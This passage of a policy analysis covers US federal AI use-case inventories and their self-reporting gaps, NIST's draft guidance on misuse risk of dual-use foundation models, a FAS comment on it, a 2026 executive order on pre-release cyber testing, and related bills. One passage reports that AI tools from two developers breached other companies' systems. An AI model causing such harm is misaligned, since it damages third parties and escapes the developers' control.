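FAS and its co-signers had asked to keep the existing level of detail and got much of it. The people a system affects lose the most from what was dropped. The veteran in Langevin's example could still find out whether the VA has an appeal process for its fraud model, but the VA would no longer have to report how it tells veterans about the model or whether they can opt out of it.

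Vendors and reporters benefited from having company names in the entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) used the names to count 102 uses of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 of Anthropic's Claude. The Claude count also gives an idea of how much work agencies faced when the administration ordered them to stop using Anthropic's software.

OMB also let agencies report 20 common uses in bulk, including drafting documents and writing code, unless a use is high-impact. This seems sensible, as few people need a separate entry for each office that uses a writing assistant. A change to the rules on retired systems could matter more. In 2024 agencies had to keep these systems on the list and mark them as no longer in use. Now an agency can delete a retired system after reporting it once more, so anyone investigating an old decision may have to find an earlier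 version of the list.

### The 2025 inventory

OMB published the combined list in April 2026. It contains 3,611 uses, of which 445 are high-impact, and the VA accounts for 215 of the high-impact uses. Government Executive reported growth of 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put it at nearly 70%.

Both percentages are calculated correctly, but from different counts for 2024. The total is 105% above the early count of 1,757 and 69% above the later count of 2,133. The 69% figure is the fairer comparison because the later count covered 41 agencies, while Martorana's summary in mid-January 2025 covered 37.

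Even that overstates how fast AI use grew. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting, not its use of AI. It had started including research projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%.

The share of systems in the riskier category fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, although their number rose from 351. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those with a rights or safety label in 2024, 175 were later labeled high-impact. The other 32 were not, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. Eight uses with no rights or safety label in 2024 were also labeled high-impact.

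### Agencies reporting on themselves

The main objection to relying on these figures is that they are all self-reported. Agencies decide what to list, how to classify it and what to say about its safeguards. GAO found most of the early inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

The Justice Department's AI inventory, posted in January 2026, had 50 entries for the FBI. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the bureau's chief AI officer told a conference later that year that it had 139 approved uses. The gap doesn't prove that the FBI hid anything. A spokesperson said the additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory, and the bureau may lawfully withhold some of them. But a yearly list can be badly out of date when an agency adds systems this quickly.

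The same delay affected Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration officers check a face or fingerprints against government records. Officers began using it in May 2025, and the news site 404 Media revealed it before DHS listed it in its inventory the following January. At that point ICE had no appeal process for the app and had not finished its impact assessment, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The public learned about these missing safeguards from the inventory, which lends some support to Langevin's position.

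Agencies have more discretion over how they classify their systems. The high-impact label depends on whether a system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision, so an agency can argue that its software merely assists an officer. In January 2026, DHS labeled 51 systems high-impact. It gave a separate label to 46 others that belong to a presumed high-impact category but that officials decided are not high-impact. One of the 46 is a Palantir tool that pulls information from records to help ICE find people. DHS reasoned that the tool produces only address data.

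This test predates the Trump administration. Hysen applied the same wording in December 2024 when he decided that 27 systems were not rights- or safety-impacting, and Just Security objected then that people tend to defer to automated outputs even when they are supposed to review them. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. That would cover many more systems, some of them trivial, but it would leave less to the judgement of the agency that wants to use them. Even within DHS, agencies apply the current test differently. Brookings found that ICE tended to exclude systems that were not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection labelled some systems high-impact even though it said their output was not the sole basis for action.

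Agencies' reports on systems labeled high-impact are often incomplete too. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation in 2025 lacked some of the risk details that OMB requires, according to Brookings. The FBI had not completed the safeguards for any of its nine high-impact systems. Friedler said the VA gave more detail about its protections for veterans in 2024 than in 2025.

Agencies were due to have their safeguards in place by 3 April 2026. The Justice Department missed the deadline and was slow to post an updated list. DHS posted an update in July, in which ICE moved a licence-plate reader back from full operation to a pilot. Pilots can be exempt from most of the requirements. FedScoop reported that ICE also deleted its statement about the reader's safeguards, in which it had said only that they were in progress.

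Langevin cited California's AB 302 as a model for states and cities. The 2023 law requires an inventory of high-risk automated systems in state government. The state's technology department surveyed agencies for the first inventory and reported in 2025 that none used a high-risk system. California's prisons had been using COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, for years.

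## Setting rules for AI developers through NIST and Congress

Purchasing rules and inventories cover the AI that the government uses. They do little to address how companies should handle the dangers of their most powerful models, which the federal government left mostly to voluntary guidance in 2024. Langevin co-wrote one text on this subject, an August 2024 comment with Jack Titus. Two weeks later, she was quoted in support of three bills in Congress.

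### The July 2024 draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as NIST AI 800-1, is about people who deliberately use a model to cause harm, such as by making a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or producing sexual images of real people without their consent. It covers "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and are, or could easily become, very good at tasks that threaten security or public health. The institute left accidents, bias and made-up answers to other guidance.

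The institute set seven objectives. A developer should anticipate misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, release the model only once the risk is under control, watch for misuse afterwards, and be open about all of this. Each objective comes with practices, recommendations and a list of records to keep, but the developer decides how much risk is too much.

Titus and Langevin liked most of the draft. They thought the lists of records did more for transparency than any comparable guidance, and they welcomed the advice to estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before training it. They also praised the institute for insisting that if a model is safe only as long as nobody can steal it, the developer should reduce the risk of theft before building it.

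They also praised the idea of a margin of safety. If a developer can accept a 5% chance of some harm, it might release a model only when it estimates the chance at 3% or lower. The gap allows for mistakes in testing and for tricks that users discover after release.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The comment's first criticism concerns how developers measure risk. Suppose criminals attacking hospital networks succeed in 10 of every 100 attempts with the tools they already have and in 12 of 100 with help from a new model. The absolute risk is 12 in 100, and the marginal risk, the part the model adds, is 2 in 100.

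A developer that looks only at the absolute figure will blame its model for break-ins that would have happened anyway. The marginal figure can also mislead, because the baseline changes as new models are released. If each developer compares its model with everything already on the market, five releases in a row could each add two successes per 100 attempts, doubling the success rate from 10 to 20 without any developer reporting an increase of more than two. Titus and Langevin don't make this argument, but it is a good reason to want both figures.

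They were too harsh in writing that the guidance did not mention the distinction. In Practice 1.2, the institute had already told developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with the attacker's other tools. It also cited work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues that the comment relies on for the same point.

The comment also recommends that developers consider "available affordances", the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world. A model in a chat window can write a convincing scam email, but the same model connected to an email account and a list of addresses can send ten thousand of them. Testing the model alone would miss part of the risk, because this access makes it more dangerous without making it more capable. IAPS, another policy institute, also recommended considering affordances in its comment on the draft.

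Titus and Langevin wanted qualitative assessments alongside test scores, and testers with first-hand experience of the harms in question. They admitted that setting a limit would still be hard. They cited an OpenAI study of whether a model helped people create biological threats, where the company struggled to turn the results into a threshold.

### When to stop development

The second criticism is about wording. In Practice 2.2, the institute told developers to "Plan to adjust deployment or development strategies" if misuse risk becomes unacceptable before safeguards are ready. In Practice 3.2, which deals with theft, it told them to "Adjust or halt further development" until the risk is under control.

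A hypothetical developer tests its model by asking untrained volunteers to carry out a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure with the model's help. Its limit is 5 successes per 100 volunteers. Halfway through training, 4 in 100 succeed, and the developer forecasts 8 when training ends in six weeks. Filters that would lower the number to 2 will not be ready for three months.

Under Practice 2.2, the developer can finish training on schedule and still follow the guidance by holding back the release until the filters work. Practice 3.2 covers theft of the finished model. A thief could run the model without the filters, so delaying the release doesn't help. If its security is too weak, the developer has to change its training plans or stop training until the security is good enough.

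The difference in wording may therefore have been deliberate. Outsiders can't misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it or an employee helps them, so delaying release is a real remedy for ordinary misuse. Titus and Langevin treated the difference as an inconsistency and wanted Practice 2.2 to read "Plan to adjust or halt further development or deployment". Their best argument was that leading developers had already promised more at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, where they committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

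Even with the new wording, the developer in the example could choose to adjust and never halt. The comment's other proposal, which would probably have had more effect, was for developers to write down how they would decide that a risk had become unmanageable, considering how severe and how likely the harm was and whether a fix was feasible. The developer would then have had to decide in advance whether to stop training when it forecast that 8 volunteers would succeed or wait until 8 did. Titus and Langevin did not suggest any thresholds.

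### Testing during training and releasing in stages

Their third criticism was that the draft offered too little to engineers who want to make the model itself safer. Its appendix of example safeguards covered security and misuse detection in more detail than training. They proposed two additions.

One was repeated safety testing during development. The developer keeps a set of tests for the main risks, runs it at intervals, and moves to the next stage only if the model meets the required standard. It adds new tests as people find new weaknesses. The developer in the example would then learn about the problem halfway through, before it had spent the money and had customers waiting.

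The other was staged release. A company might start with its own staff, then add selected outside testers, then sell access to the model through its own servers, and finally let anyone download it. The company checks for problems before each step. The last step matters most because the company can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

The draft already included some of this. Its appendix suggested widening access gradually and returning to an earlier version if necessary, and the institute advised developers to consider periodic tests when their forecasts were uncertain. Titus and Langevin added the idea of a pass mark that a model must reach before its development continues.

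### What other groups asked for

Some other comments objected to the draft's substance. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, argued that the institute was recommending practices nobody yet knew how to do well. It asked for practices that lacked technical guidance to be labelled "aspirational". ICLE, a law and economics research centre, called the draft overly restrictive. It argued that almost any technology is "dual-use", and that advice to guard a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) makes no sense for open-source projects that exist to share them.

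ICLE's point about open source is serious. Its complaint that the draft seemed to recommend a broad liability framework is weaker, because the institute proposed voluntary practices and did not say who should pay for harm.

The research group MIRI urged more caution in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It asked for "red lines" in development, outside review of each company's risk thresholds, and a way to withdraw dangerous models quickly. It also wanted future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

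SIIA and MIRI both recognized that tests of AI models are unreliable. SIIA concluded that the government should expect less of developers until the science improves. MIRI worried that passing a test would give false reassurance, and thought uncertainty was often a reason to be more careful. The choice depends largely on whether it would be worse to hold back a harmless model or release a dangerous one. Titus and Langevin were closer to MIRI on stopping development, but they accepted the draft's focus on misuse.

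That focus on malicious users looks narrower now. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Guidance about misuse is of limited help if a system causes harm without a malicious user.

### The second draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published a new version of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president. The table compares it with the first draft on the points that Titus and Langevin raised.

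| Request in the comment | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish marginal risk | Comparison with an attacker's other tools | Marginal risk named in the scope and in the advice on risk assessment |
| Use qualitative methods and more varied testers | Outside experts | Qualitative and quantitative assessment, and testers with diverse perspectives |
| Plan to "adjust or halt" | "Plan to adjust" | Processes for adjusting plans "as necessary" |
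| Criteria for unmanageable risk | Thresholds set by the developer | No separate practice on setting thresholds |
| Test throughout development | To be considered if forecasts are uncertain | Recommended during and after training |
| Release in stages | One item under limiting access | A safeguard in its own right |

The institute moved towards what Titus and Langevin wanted on measurement and safeguards, but away from it on stopping development. In the first draft's appendix, a developer without adequate safeguards might "not develop the model at all", whereas the most drastic option listed in the second draft's appendix is a delay. The institute also removed cancellation from the options for a risky release, though it kept "adjust or halt" for theft. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked the institute to recommend that companies decide what level of risk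 is unacceptable before they start measuring.

More than 70 experts had sent comments, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, so the improvements should not be credited to FAS. The Center for AI Policy saw changes that matched its feedback, and The AI Alliance wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. SIIA and ICLE both supported using marginal risk, which they hoped would keep open models from being treated more strictly than comparable technology.

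The document Titus and Langevin wanted to strengthen is probably still a draft. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version since.

### The institute's new role

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, complained that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST to evaluate the safety of models. FedScoop's *Kratsios* reports that he wanted NIST to return to measurement and standards, which industry could use for its own tests. The Commerce Department still expected the centre to evaluate AI that might threaten national security.

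By October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still works with companies on tests, including one for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its own research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

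### A voluntary review before release

The administration gave security agencies the main role in its newest testing scheme. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", while NIST is only consulted.

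A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

Under the 2024 draft, developers would have set their own limits for many kinds of misuse and told the public how they managed them. The order instead has the government set a secret threshold, and only for cyberattacks. Because the review takes place shortly before release, it offers little help in deciding when to stop building a model, the question that most concerned Titus and Langevin.

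The review is also voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that it could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may question how voluntary the review is if the government is willing to require such suspensions.

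Outsiders can't easily judge the scheme. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September.

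*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, by other authors at the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that independent, federally funded research centres run the classified tests, with the NSA still making the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Langevin is not known to have commented publicly on the order.

### Three bills in Congress

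In their comment, Titus and Langevin wrote that voluntary guidance "cannot replace the need for robust policy and regulation". They did not say which agency should regulate, what developers should have to do or what the penalty should be.

SIIA pointed out that guidance can become law without much further debate. Colorado's AI law already drew on NIST's work, and SIIA feared that other lawmakers would make the new practices compulsory too. If they did, a developer could have a legal duty to "adjust" or to "halt", so the argument over Practice 2.2 matters more in practice than it seems to.

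Langevin's only known statement on particular bills is the quotation that the Federation of American Scientists published on 12 September 2024, the day after the House science committee approved them. It supports three bills:

- **The Expanding AI Voices Act** would have written an existing National Science Foundation (NSF) programme into law and broadened it. The programme helps historically Black colleges, tribal colleges and other minority-serving institutions build up AI research, partly through partnerships with the national AI research institutes.
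- **The Small Business AI Act** would have told NIST to work with the Small Business Administration on case studies, benchmarks and advice for small firms that want to use AI. It would also have directed them to existing material such as the AI Risk Management Framework.
- **The NSF AI Education Act** would have let the foundation award AI scholarships in fields such as farming and manufacturing, and fellowships for teachers and school counsellors. It also provided for outreach to rural and tribal institutions.

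FAS backed the small business bill as a way to spread the economic benefits of AI. It backed the education bill because it sees science education and equity as helping the country compete. Langevin said the research and education bills would give "underrepresented voices" a say in how AI is developed. She added that small firms would feel able to use AI "safely and securely".

She also called the three bills a vision for "the equitable and safe use of AI". The word "equitable" is accurate, since the bills would have directed money and training to people and places that tend to miss out. "Safe" fits less well, because the small business bill would have produced voluntary advice, and none of the three would have required an AI developer to test a model, report a danger or delay a release.

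Langevin and FAS had not necessarily given up on regulation within two weeks. The House science committee oversees bodies such as NSF and NIST, which fund research and write guidance, so its bills were unlikely to include binding rules for AI companies. FAS had also published a separate proposal for legal protection for outside researchers who test AI models. Still, the bills Langevin is on record as supporting would not have filled the gap described in the comment.

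None of them became law. They lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, as did the bill to stop agencies from buying personal data without a warrant.

In the next Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which shared some of the same aims. According to MacKenzie's *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*, it includes measures on AI education and a permanent national system to give researchers and students computing power and data. The bill would also put the former AI Safety Institute into law, with $10 million in funding. MacKenzie's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the proposal thoughtful but argued that a national framework must begin with mandatory testing.
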